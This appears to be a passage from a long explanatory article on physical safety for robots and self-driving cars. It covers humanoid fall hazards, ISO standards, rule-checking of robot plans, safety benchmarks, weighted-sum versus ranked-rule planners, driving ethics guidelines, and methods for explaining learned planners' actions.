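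The tool also matters, because the same force on a hundredth of the area produces 100 times the pressure. An arm that is safe with a padded gripper may not be safe with a screwdriver. Installers measure the forces and pressures, and BSI's text includes an annex on validating them. According to ANSI, the American standards body, the new Part 1 also specifies how to test the maximum force of the robots it places in Class I.

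### When a stop makes the robot fall

Both methods depend on a stopped robot being safe. When an ordinary arm loses power, brakes hold its joints in place. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop that cuts the power may make the robot fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. IEEE (2025) points out in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed or stable without active control.

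The danger grows with the robot's weight. Digit 5, a humanoid from the American company Agility Robotics, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. If its centre of mass dropped by 0.8 m in a fall, it would release about 1,000 joules. The arm in the example above delivers about 1.6 joules to the chest when moving at its limit of 0.63 m/s. A falling robot wouldn't put all its energy into one person, but the difference is far too large for padding to offset. A robot of this height could also topple onto someone standing outside the separation distance of 1.2 m.

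Manufacturers are trying several ways to keep robots from toppling over. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* describes a two-legged robot from the German company Neura Robotics that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg). The company's founder says the robot tries to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, collapses onto itself instead of toppling. Dexmate, a California company, puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low.

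Digit 5 can stop or sit down when its sensors detect someone nearby, and it gives visual and audible signals before it moves. A safety controller separate from the robot's main AI triggers these responses. But if sitting down took two seconds after a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover almost 3.4 m before the robot was seated. The robot would therefore have to start sitting down much earlier than a robot arm has to start braking, or else stand still under power first and then sit down.

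The safety record is thin. According to Mint, humanoid makers say they know of no serious injuries or deaths caused by these robots, though one kicked a small child during a performance in China. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that Agility's robots have logged more than 65,000 hours of operation. But earlier Digit models had to work behind barriers, so those hours are little evidence of how safe a Digit is beside people. Agility expects to give the first customers early access to Digit 5 in the first half of 2027.

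### Standards for balancing robots

No existing standard fully covers a walking robot in a factory. A proposal on BSI's website explains that ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving from place to place. The standard for driverless industrial trucks, ISO 3691-4, excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482, for service robots, doesn't address industrial sites. Even an arm mounted on a driverless truck is only partly covered, because ISO's *Robotics* (2025), Part 1 of ISO 10218, excludes hazards from the truck's mobility.

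ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, applies to robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These include four-legged robots and self-balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that one practical reason for this approach is that the industry finds it hard to agree on what counts as a humanoid.

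ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026, the committee was reviewing a draft that national standards bodies could still ask to change. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. Part 1 covers only the robots, and ISO plans a separate Part 2 on integrating them into applications. Neither part will establish whether a humanoid is safe at home, because the draft excludes robots in non-industrial environments. Another early draft, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is meant to set requirements common to industrial and service robots.

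China is preparing its own rules. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) reports a draft plan for at least 100 humanoid standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety governance. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard barring humanoid robots* reports that the industry ministry has also proposed a mandatory ethics standard and that China produced more than 40,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026. At that rate, many thousands will be in use before the safety standards are complete.

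### Harm that depends on meaning

A robot can do serious harm without moving fast or pushing hard. A household robot asked to top up a glass could poison someone by pouring bleach into it, even if the robot kept its distance from everyone and handled the bottle gently.

*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that handle objects, distinguishes four kinds of safety. Physical safety concerns harm to people, objects and the robot itself. Semantic safety covers hazardous instructions, misunderstood goals and omitted constraints that make an otherwise plausible action unsafe. Procedural safety concerns the order and preconditions of the steps. For example, a robot might understand "clear the kitchen" correctly and still start a fire by putting a cloth on the hob before it has cooled. Operational safety concerns when the robot should stop acting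 on its own.

Under ISO 10218, an engineer would look for hazards like these in a risk assessment before the robot started work, which is possible because an industrial application has a known task and known materials. When a robot accepts new instructions every few minutes, an engineer has no time to assess each one, so the robot's software has to do part of the assessment during operation.

Google DeepMind uses two models to control a robot. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that interprets the instruction, monitors the scene and plans the steps. It then calls a separate vision-language-action model to control the robot's movements. The reasoning model can refuse a step, request human help or call a function that stops the robot. But it can also approve a sensible step that the other model then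 carries out badly, for example by knocking over a bottle of bleach while reaching for water.

### Written rules

Developers can give a reasoning model a list of rules in ordinary language, which researchers call a constitution. The best-known rule of this kind is Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Taken literally, the ban on inaction would require a robot to take cigarettes away from smokers.

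*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) measures how well a model's judgements agree with people's, and how much a constitution of such rules improves the agreement. Each test item combines an instruction with a description of the context, and sometimes a picture of the scene. A vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, judges whether the instruction is desirable.

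The paper also examines constitutions that software amends automatically, and the trade-off between specific and universal rules. A specific rule, such as "never pour cleaning products into a drinking glass", is easy to apply but wouldn't stop the robot from pouring antifreeze. A universal rule, such as "do not cause harm", covers both liquids, but the model has to work out that antifreeze is poisonous. Adding an amendment for every failure makes the constitution longer and its rules more likely to conflict.

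The model can also ignore the rules. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) notes that prompting a model to behave a certain way doesn't guarantee that it will, and that small changes in wording can change its response. Training a model on a constitution makes good behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it either. People can also get robots that take instructions in ordinary language to accept harmful ones.

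### Checking the plan

Instead of relying on the model to follow a written rule, engineers can turn the rule into a formal condition and have a separate program check the robot's plan against it. For the bleach, the condition might be

always not (x is a cleaning product, y is a drinking vessel, and x is in y)

The program replaces x and y with the objects the perception system has identified and works out what each planned step would change. If the plan is to pick up the bottle, move it over the glass and tilt it, the first two steps satisfy the condition but the third breaks it, so the program rejects the plan before the robot moves. A similar condition can control the order of steps, for instance by requiring the hob to be cool before the robot puts anything on it.

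Such a check gives the same answer every time it receives the same plan and object labels. Like a car's safety filter, it can record which rule it enforced, but it relies on the perception system to label objects correctly. If that system labels the bottle "lemonade", the plan will pass. Someone also has to turn the rule into a test that software can apply reliably while the system is running, which Ramnauth and colleagues describe as difficult for human ideas such as "do not escalate conflict".

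Grounded Observer, a system built by Ramnauth and colleagues, uses one model to propose actions and another to check them against rules kept outside the first model. When a proposal breaks a rule, the system can block it, ask for a new one or redirect the interaction. Developers can change the rules without retraining the model that proposes the actions. Ramnauth and colleagues used the system for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. They say it provides no absolute formal guarantee, partly because the observer's assessment of the situation may be wrong and partly because social norms are hard to define. The trials involved social behaviour, so they provide little evidence that the design would prevent a physical accident.

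*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that combines a learned predictor with a shield, which applies fixed rules based on the particular robot's physical properties, such as its size, joint limits and stopping distance. Another part of the system proposes 8 or 16 possible movements. The predictor ranks them by expected progress and risk, and the shield removes any that break its rules, however highly the predictor ranked them. If none remain, the robot stops, then tries to back out, then replans, and finally asks a person to take control.

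The experiment with simulated robots shows why Zhong and colleagues don't rely on the predictor for safety. Even with the full method, the system failed to predict 14% of collisions, down from 21% without it. Over 600 simulated attempts, the full system's task completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than with the shield alone and 3 points higher than with the ranking alone, though the 3-point difference could be due to chance.

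The shield's guarantee covers only the limits it has been given. Zhong and colleagues exclude hazards outside the robot model, such as an unexpected load or a blind spot in the sensors. A shield based on size and stopping distance also would not detect anything wrong with the bleach, since a bottle of bleach and a bottle of water can have the same shape and weight. A household robot would also need a check that accounts for what objects are, and that check depends much more on learned models.

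### What the safety benchmarks measure

The 2025 paper on constitutions introduced the ASIMOV benchmark, a set of test questions about semantic safety. For the second version, described in *ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, Google DeepMind's researchers used generative models to make realistic images and videos of scenes that turn from safe to unsafe. Parada's July 2026 post introduced another benchmark in the series, ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a reasoning model that directs other software.

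| Benchmark | What the model must do | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| ASIMOV | Judge whether an instruction is desirable in a given scene | Whether a robot would act on the judgement |
| ASIMOV-2.0 | Recognize risks, reason about them and trigger an intervention | Whether a physical robot would stop in time |
| ASIMOV-Agentic | Refuse unsafe steps, judge whether a task is possible and ask for help when unsure | Whether the robot carries out the approved steps safely |

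A model can therefore do well on all three and still control a robot dangerously. Kim and colleagues find a similar gap across the field. Some tests screen plans, others record whether a task ended safely, and others measure how well the robot detects faults, recovers from them or controls its contact with objects. Tests that only count completed tasks can miss unsafe behavior along the way, such as a robot carrying a knife past someone's face to put it in a drawer.

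The second ASIMOV project also trained models to reason in text about the limits of a particular robot, such as how much it can lift. The project page says that this text makes the model's safety reasoning "interpretable and transparent". A person can read the text, but high scores for obeying the limits don't show that the model obeyed them because of it.

The latest published results come from *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), which reports that the model outperformed its previous version, ER 1.6, and other leading models on two safety tests, one on following safety instructions and one on detecting people nearby. It also reports that the model stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. These are the developer's own tests, and outperforming other models does not show whether the remaining errors are rare enough for a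 robot that works beside people.

Hansen and Xu report results from two tests of how well the model follows a task on video. It chose the correct level of progress, out of five, 57.4% of the time. When it had to find the moment of an event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, it scored 91.3% and was off by 0.96 seconds on average. Neither test measures how quickly the model notices a person. But if it were 0.96 seconds late in recognizing someone approaching at 1.6 m/s, the person would have walked about 1.5 m, which is more than the separation distance in the earlier example.

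According to Parada, a key requirement of collaborative safety standards is that a robot comes to a safe stop when someone gets too close. The standards also require the stop to work reliably and within a known time. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes its models' ability to stop when people enter the work area as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including any setting where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A company using the model in a robot near people would therefore need a separate stopping system, with sensors and reaction times that an inspector can test.

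## How does a machine choose when every option carries some risk?

Safety limits remove the worst actions but usually leave several others. A car behind a cyclist can follow slowly, pass close or pass wide, and each choice carries some chance of a collision. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) notes that driving always means accepting some risk. A machine that accepted none would stand still, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

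Many planners generate a set of candidate trajectories, predict where other road users will be during each one, and score each trajectory. The car follows the one with the best score for a fraction of a second, and then the planner repeats the process. The scoring method determines how the car weighs one person's safety against another's, against obeying the law, or against a passenger's time.

### A truck, a cyclist and a solid line

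Suppose a truck has stopped and blocks most of the lane, and a cyclist has stopped beside it to talk to the driver. The center line is solid, so cars may not cross it, but the oncoming lane is empty. A self-driving car behind the truck has three options. Its developers want it to leave cyclists at least 1.5 m of room.

| Candidate | Room left for the cyclist | Missing room | Crosses the line | Delay |
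|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | ample | 0 m | no | until the truck or cyclist moves |
| Squeeze past | 0.5 m | 1 m | no | none |
| Cross the line | 2 m | 0 m | yes | none |

### Adding up the costs

The most common method is a weighted sum. Each candidate x gets a cost

J(x) = w₁·c₁(x) + w₂·c₂(x) + … + wₙ·cₙ(x)

where each c measures something undesirable and each w is a weight that engineers choose. The planner picks the candidate with the lowest total.

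Suppose the penalties are 100 per metre of missing room, 20 for crossing a solid line and 0.5 per second of expected delay. Squeezing past then has a penalty of 100 and crossing the line has a penalty of 20, which waiting reaches at an expected delay of 40 seconds. The car waits if the expected delay is shorter than that and otherwise crosses the line, much as many human drivers would.

If the line were a concrete barrier, the car could only wait or squeeze past the cyclist. With the same weights, it would squeeze past once the predicted delay exceeded 200 seconds, which the engineers may never have intended. Raising the first weight to 1,000 would only move the threshold to about 33 minutes.

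*Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) points out that a weighted sum sets a "finite exchange rate" between objectives, so a large enough gain on a minor objective can outweigh a loss on a more important one. Fixed weights preserve a priority only if engineers know how large each penalty can become. A delivery robot that should keep off lawns, for example, can accumulate a much larger lawn penalty on a long route than on a short one, so weights that work on one route may fail on another.

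### Ranking the rules

If designers rank a machine's requirements by priority, they don't have to decide how much of one harm equals a given amount of another. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) describe a method they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. A rule is a function that measures how badly an outcome violates a requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, though some pairs may be left unranked.

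Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the ranking is complete, the planner compares candidates on the top rule and moves to the next rule only to break a tie.

The rules measure degrees of violation because a car may have no good option left. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring a collision with a person by the kinetic energy transferred to the body, so that a car unable to avoid the collision still slows as much as possible.

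Suppose the car behind the truck has three rules, in order of priority: avoid harm, don't cross the line, and make progress. The first rule eliminates squeezing past. Waiting and crossing the line tie on that rule, but the second rule eliminates crossing. The car waits as long as the truck and the cyclist stay there, because no amount of delay can outweigh a higher rule. The same strict ordering would protect the cyclist at the concrete barrier.

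Censi and colleagues avoid the endless wait by adding a rule against staying blocked and ranking it above lane keeping. In planning tests for a research car, they tried two versions of this rulebook with a stationary vehicle in the way. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the car crossed the lane boundary. When lane keeping ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and passed closer to the vehicle. With a cyclist beside the truck, the order matters much more:

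| Ranking, highest first | What the car does |
|---|---|
| avoid harm, obey the line, avoid staying blocked | waits |
| avoid harm, avoid staying blocked, obey the line | crosses the line |
| avoid staying blocked, obey the line, avoid harm | squeezes past the cyclist |

In a second test, on blame, the researchers made two oncoming vehicles appear about 12 m ahead, one in each lane, when the car was going too fast to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When the researchers ranked collisions that would be the car's fault as worse than those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was on the wrong side of the road. This ranking reduced the company's liability but made the impact harder.

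Strict ranking can also give tiny differences too much influence. If the planner estimates that crossing the line is slightly riskier than waiting, the harm rule alone determines the choice. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) warns that a car may stand still for a negligible gain in clearance, giving up substantial progress. Its method treats candidates as tied when they differ by less than a set tolerance. Jia and How also use tolerances, and their method can discard candidates that leave the robot standing still. Discarding those candidates would make the car behind the truck cross the line, but at the barrier it would leave squeezing past as the only choice.

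*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) describes the two methods as extremes of one framework. A weighted sum corresponds to a rulebook that gives every rule the same rank, while a strict ranking puts all the rules in order. Engineers can also rank groups of rules and use weights within each group.

Computing time is another reason to compromise. A strict ranking may require the planner to solve several optimization problems one after another, several times a second. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) instead solve a single problem in which the weights for safety, traffic law, comfort and efficiency differ by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that a large enough gain in comfort could still outweigh a safety violation.

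In 150 simulated scenarios based on recorded traffic, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was within 0.04 percentage points of the recorded human drivers'. It did worse than the drivers on some rules, including speed limits, where its compliance was 2.3 percentage points lower. The planner is a research prototype from Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, and not a production system, according to the paper.

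### Dividing the risk

The truck example reduced harm to one number, the room left for the cyclist. In a 2023 paper in Nature Machine Intelligence, Geisslinger and colleagues calculate a separate risk for each road user. Each risk is R = p·H, where p is the probability of a collision and H is the estimated harm on a scale from 0 to 1.

Harm (H) depends on how suddenly the collision changes a person's speed, on the area of impact, and on whether a vehicle protects them. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg including the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 m/s and the car's by about 0.6 m/s. The model deliberately leaves out age and gender.

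The planner first applies a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a trajectory above that limit only if no acceptable one is available. It then calculates

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

| Term | What it measures | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| J_B | average risk across road users | keep overall risk low |
| J_E | average difference in risk between pairs of road users | treat people equally |
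| J_M | greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely | protect the worst-off |
| J_R | risk to people who are partly responsible for it | reduce the weight given to their risk |

The planner first rules out trajectories that exceed a limit on acceptable risk, then ranks the rest by a weighted sum of risk, comfort and travel time. If no trajectory falls within the limit, it ranks them by risk alone. The method still requires a way to set the weights.

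Suppose the risks behind the truck, in chances per hundred million, are as follows. Waiting also carries some risk, because another driver could hit the stopped car. The last column adds J_B and J_E with equal weights and leaves out the other terms.

| Candidate | Car's occupants | Cyclist | Average (J_B) | Difference (J_E) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Squeeze past | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
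| Cross the line | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |

The car crosses the line only because crossing makes the risks more equal, even though waiting would be safer for the cyclist and no more dangerous for the occupants. Philosophers use such cases in the levelling-down objection to equality, which is that a change can reduce inequality by making someone worse off and nobody better off. The car would wait if the equality term had less than half the weight of the average.

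Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded in real traffic and others written to be dangerous. They gave equal weight to every principle except responsibility, which they left out because the simulated road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which minimized only the risk to its own car, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

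The comparison used the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, because most risks were close to zero under all three planners. Both planners that considered risk reduced it for everyone. The self-driving car faced about the same risk under the ethical planner as under the selfish one, but other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, faced much less under the ethical planner. Pedestrians and cyclists still bore more risk than people in vehicles, because a collision harms them more.

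The ethical planner chooses its trajectories using the same model that produces these risk figures, which partly guarantees a good result. The simulated accidents are a more independent test. They broadly agreed with the risk figures, except that harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The simulations are good evidence that the method changes the planner's choices, but weak evidence that it would reduce injuries to cyclists.

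*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also examines planning from different road users' points of view. It finds that their risks generally differ from the car's and warns that minimizing the car's risk may increase theirs.

### What each method can explain

If the planner stores the scores of its candidates, engineers can read an explanation directly from the calculation that chose the action. The three methods give different kinds of explanation for the car behind the truck:

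| Method | Choice | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | wait | The rule against crossing the line eliminated the alternative. |
| Weighted sum, with an expected delay of 60 seconds | cross | Waiting cost 30 and crossing cost 20. |
| Risk distribution | cross | Crossing raised the average risk from 1 to 1.5 but halved the difference. |

A passenger can understand the first explanation and disagree with it. The second is just as accurate, but it gives a reason only to someone who knows the weights and why crossing a line carries a penalty of 20. An engineer with the weights can calculate that the car would have waited if it had expected a delay of less than 40 seconds. The third shows who bears the risk, though it also depends on weights.

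Even a ranked explanation depends on how engineers define the rules. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) defines 19 driving rules, ranks them in groups and tests the ranking on pairs of trajectories for which people had stated a preference. The ranking agreed with those preferences about 81% of the time. Individual annotators typically agreed with the majority about 84% of the time, so a much higher score would be hard to reach.

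The researchers then changed the clearance rules to use the direction the car is facing, instead of its future path, to classify another vehicle as in front or to the side. The preferred trajectory changed in 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251. An engineer could therefore change the stated reason for many choices without changing the choices.

The scores also explain only the choice among the options the planner generated. If it never generated the option of crossing the line, the record would correctly show that the car chose waiting over squeezing past because of the harm rule, but a passenger would still not know why the car stayed behind the truck.

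### Rankings for learned planners

Rulebooks originally guided planners that search among trajectories, but a learned planner may produce a trajectory without scoring it against any rules. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) describes some systems that use learned costs to select a trajectory and others that use handwritten rules to check a learned planner's output. Recent work tries to build the ranking of rules into training or into the final choice of trajectory.

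*Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) uses a ranking of objectives to set the weights in a learned driver's reward, the score that training maximizes. Abouelazm and colleagues object that such methods still combine all the objectives into one number. They trained a driver in the CARLA simulator to predict separate results for safety, risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort, and used a ranking of these objectives to eliminate actions. They compared it with a similar driver trained on a weighted sum, testing at junctions that had no traffic lights and were not used in its training.

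| Traffic, as a share of the maximum | Success: weighted sum | Success: ranking | Collisions: weighted sum | Collisions: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 74% | 82% | 25% | 18% |
| 75% | 51% | 68% | 47% | 31% |
| 100% | 43% | 64% | 54% | 35% |

The ranking helped, but a driver that collides in 35% of runs is far from safe. The improvement also depended on the tolerance. Doubling it cut the success rate in the heaviest traffic to 46%, barely above the weighted sum's rate.

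Jia and How apply a ranking to a trained robot model without retraining it. Their method adjusts the model's candidate paths while it generates them, then eliminates candidates one rule at a time. In one example, a delivery robot that would have travelled 28.3 m over grass stayed off it completely. In their delivery tests, the method followed preferences better than tuned weighted sums. On robot-arm tasks, where the sizes of the costs varied less, they report that a well-tuned weighted sum did as well.

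A planner that follows a ranking can still end up with no good option if it looks only a few seconds ahead. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a car that legally starts to overtake a long truck, then reaches a traffic sign with too little room to finish or return to its lane. The paper uses reinforcement learning to anticipate such conflicts.

### Whose values should the scores reflect?

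Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules for self-driving cars. As *Ethical guidelines for self-driving automobiles* (2017) summarizes them, protecting human life must have top priority in dangerous situations. If an accident is unavoidable, the car may not distinguish between people by age, gender or physical or mental condition. In TUM's interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, headlined "Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies", commission member Christoph Lütge discussed the choice between hitting a child and hitting an older person.

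The Moral Machine, an online survey whose results Awad and colleagues published in Nature in 2018, asked people around the world whom a car should spare when it must hit someone. Answers varied between cultures, but respondents tended to favour younger people over older ones, which the German rules forbid. Defenders of those rules can argue that a majority's preference doesn't make age discrimination acceptable.

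Another objection is that the survey covers the wrong situations. Its dilemmas have certain outcomes, but a real car can only estimate probabilities and rarely has to choose between two deaths. It constantly decides how much room to leave and when to brake. IEAI, the Munich ethics institute that took part in Geisslinger's work, points out that these routine choices determine who is exposed to more risk. If a fleet passed a million cyclists a day and its planner added a one-in-ten-million chance of a collision to each pass, it would cause an extra collision every ten days on average.

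Rare dilemmas still matter, because the software will do something when one occurs, even if nobody planned for it. Geisslinger and colleagues follow a European Commission expert group in treating them as extreme cases of managing risk. The same method can then cover both routine driving and dilemmas, but it doesn't settle disagreements about values. For example, people who disagree about whether a car should protect its passengers or pedestrians first will want to weight the risks differently.

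### Who sets the rankings, and who can see them?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. Manufacturers would make the remaining choices. Their own cars used about 15 rules, but the researchers estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

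Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus, though they consider some user choice important. These two aims conflict, since research they cite suggests that passengers have an incentive to choose cars that protect them at all costs. If buyers could set the weights, pedestrians would have no say in the risk they face.

Engineers can also let software learn the scoring from human drivers. *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025) does this and reports better results in simulation than rules written by experts. With this approach, no committee has to agree on the numbers, but if the human drivers habitually passed too close to cyclists, the software could learn to do the same.

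Outsiders can rarely inspect the weights or rankings a car uses. Geisslinger and colleagues published their code, so anyone can change a weight and rerun the scenarios. Censi and colleagues, who wrote about cars a company was developing, note that their examples are not the exact specification they used. Watching a car gives only partial evidence. If it crosses the line after 40 seconds behind a truck, it may be using either a weighted sum or a ranking that includes a rule against staying blocked for too long. A tester could put up a barrier and see whether the car ever squeezes past a dummy cyclist, but a car that waits for ten minutes might still squeeze past after eleven.

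## How are explanations of actions produced?

A planner that scores its options can report the calculation that chose the action, such as the rule that kept the car behind the truck. Many learned planners have no such calculation that a person could follow, so engineers use other methods to explain what they do. The methods differ in what they take in, what they produce and how much their output could show:

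| Method | Takes in | Produces | Shows at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | a network and one input | a picture marking influential regions | where the influence came from |
| Counterfactual explanation | a network and altered inputs | a small change that alters the action | what the machine would have done after that change |
| Caption | video, sometimes with the car's motion | a sentence like a human observer's | what a person would give as the reason |
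| Reasoning before action | images, text and recent motion | a sentence, then a trajectory | a reason that helped produce the trajectory |
| Plan explanation | a robot's symbolic plan | a comparison with another plan | why the planner preferred its own plan |

### Attribution maps

An attribution map marks the parts of an image that influenced a network's output. Suppose a network plans to brake at 3 m/s² at a crossing. An engineer covers one small patch of the image at a time with a grey square and reruns the network each time. If the braking falls to 0.5 m/s² when the square covers the pedestrian, but only to 2.9 m/s² when it covers a shop sign, the map marks the pedestrian brightly and the sign faintly. Faster methods calculate how much a slight change to each pixel would change the output.

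A map shows which parts of the image influenced the network's output but not what the network detected there. A bright area over the pedestrian's legs could mean that the network detected a person, or that it responded to the white stripes behind her.

Some saliency maps look convincing only because they trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time. This destroyed what the network had learned, so any map that depended on that learning should have changed. Maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, stayed much the same and resembled the output of a program that finds edges. Maps from simple gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM did change. A method that fails this check can't explain a network's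 decisions, but passing shows only that the map depends on what the network learned.

Even a sound method can give different explanations for models that perform equally well. Spieker, Betten and colleagues measured this with 2,131 recorded driving scenes in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025). Their models predicted the car's action from descriptions of how the objects in a scene were placed and moving relative to one another, rather than from images. They trained 100 decision-tree models and 116 graph neural networks, varying only the random choices made in training. They kept the models that performed within 5% of the best one of their type, which left all 100 tree models and 32 of the networks. For each prediction, they ranked more than 40 features of the scene by influence.

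Kendall's W measures how closely the rankings agree, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the networks. Counting only correct predictions raised these averages to 0.40 and 0.14. The models agreed more about which features mattered most than about the whole ranking.

These explanations can disagree and all be true, because the models may rely on different features. But the disagreement makes an explanation of one model poor evidence about another. After a software update, a car could drive the same way for different reasons, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis. Spieker and colleagues suggest looking for a consensus explanation across many good models. That could help a developer learn which features matter for driving in general, but someone investigating a crash needs to know which features the model in that car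 relied on.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change to the input that would have altered the action. In a counterfactual test, the tester chooses the change, whereas here software searches for it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, express this as a search for an altered input x′ that minimizes

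λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is the model's output for the altered input x′, y′ is the output the person asked about, and d measures how far x′ is from the original input x. The weight λ sets the importance of reaching y′. The software raises λ until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

Several changes may be enough. In the earlier cruise-control example, a safety filter made a car brake because it was doing 20 m/s, 40 m behind a car doing 15 m/s. Any one of these changes would have allowed it to hold its speed:

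| Quantity | Actual value | Value at which the car need not brake |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 40 m | 55 m |
| Speed of the car in front | 15 m/s | 18 m/s |
| The car's own speed | 20 m/s | 17.7 m/s |

All three explanations are true. Which change is smallest depends on how a metre is weighted against a metre per second in d, and somebody has to choose that weighting. After a crash, a company might prefer the explanation about the other driver's speed.

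The search is harder with camera images, because a change too faint for a person to see can alter a network's output but explains nothing to a passenger. Zemni, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *OCTET*, therefore search for changes to whole objects, such as their position or appearance. The edited image must also look real, because a network may respond to signs of editing. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, asked people to rate three programs that remove objects from driving images. The best scored 4.61 out of 5 and the others 3.40 and 3.65. The researchers still had to discard some edits, for example when the red glare of a removed car's tail lights remained visible.

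Anyone with the software and the recording can check a counterfactual explanation by making the change it describes and running the model again. Attribution maps and captions cannot be checked this directly. But rerunning the model shows only what it does, and two models could respond identically to the change while processing the scene differently.

### Captions that imitate human observers

*Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2018) introduced a data set called BDD-X. Annotators watched nearly 7,000 driving videos and wrote down what each driver did and why. They couldn't ask the drivers, so they inferred the reasons from the videos. The researchers trained one network to control a car and another to write sentences like the annotators'. The second network's sentences can therefore be plausible without accurately describing how the first network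 produced its output.

To reduce this gap, the researchers trained the writing network to concentrate on the regions of the image to which the controller gives more weight. If the controller relied on the left side of a crossing, the sentence should be about something there. This rules out some wrong reasons but not all, because a pedestrian, a kerb and a traffic light could all be in the same region.

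Developers often score captions by how closely their wording matches a human-written sentence. "The car slows because a pedestrian is crossing" and "the car slows because a pedestrian is waiting" share seven of their eight words but describe different situations. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) criticizes such scores for measuring shallow similarity.

The paper also finds faults in later data sets. Some explanations only advise caution without naming a manoeuvre, and others mention irrelevant conditions such as sunny weather. In some cases, the annotators had seen the whole clip and cited events that happened after the action and so could not have caused it.

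### Reasoning before the action

A vision-language-action model can write a reason before it produces the trajectory, so the text can influence the action. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 works this way. Its standing instructions are to give the reasoning and then the trajectory, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). The text, which NVIDIA calls a "chain of causation", is usually a sentence or two linking a driving decision to its causes, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing".

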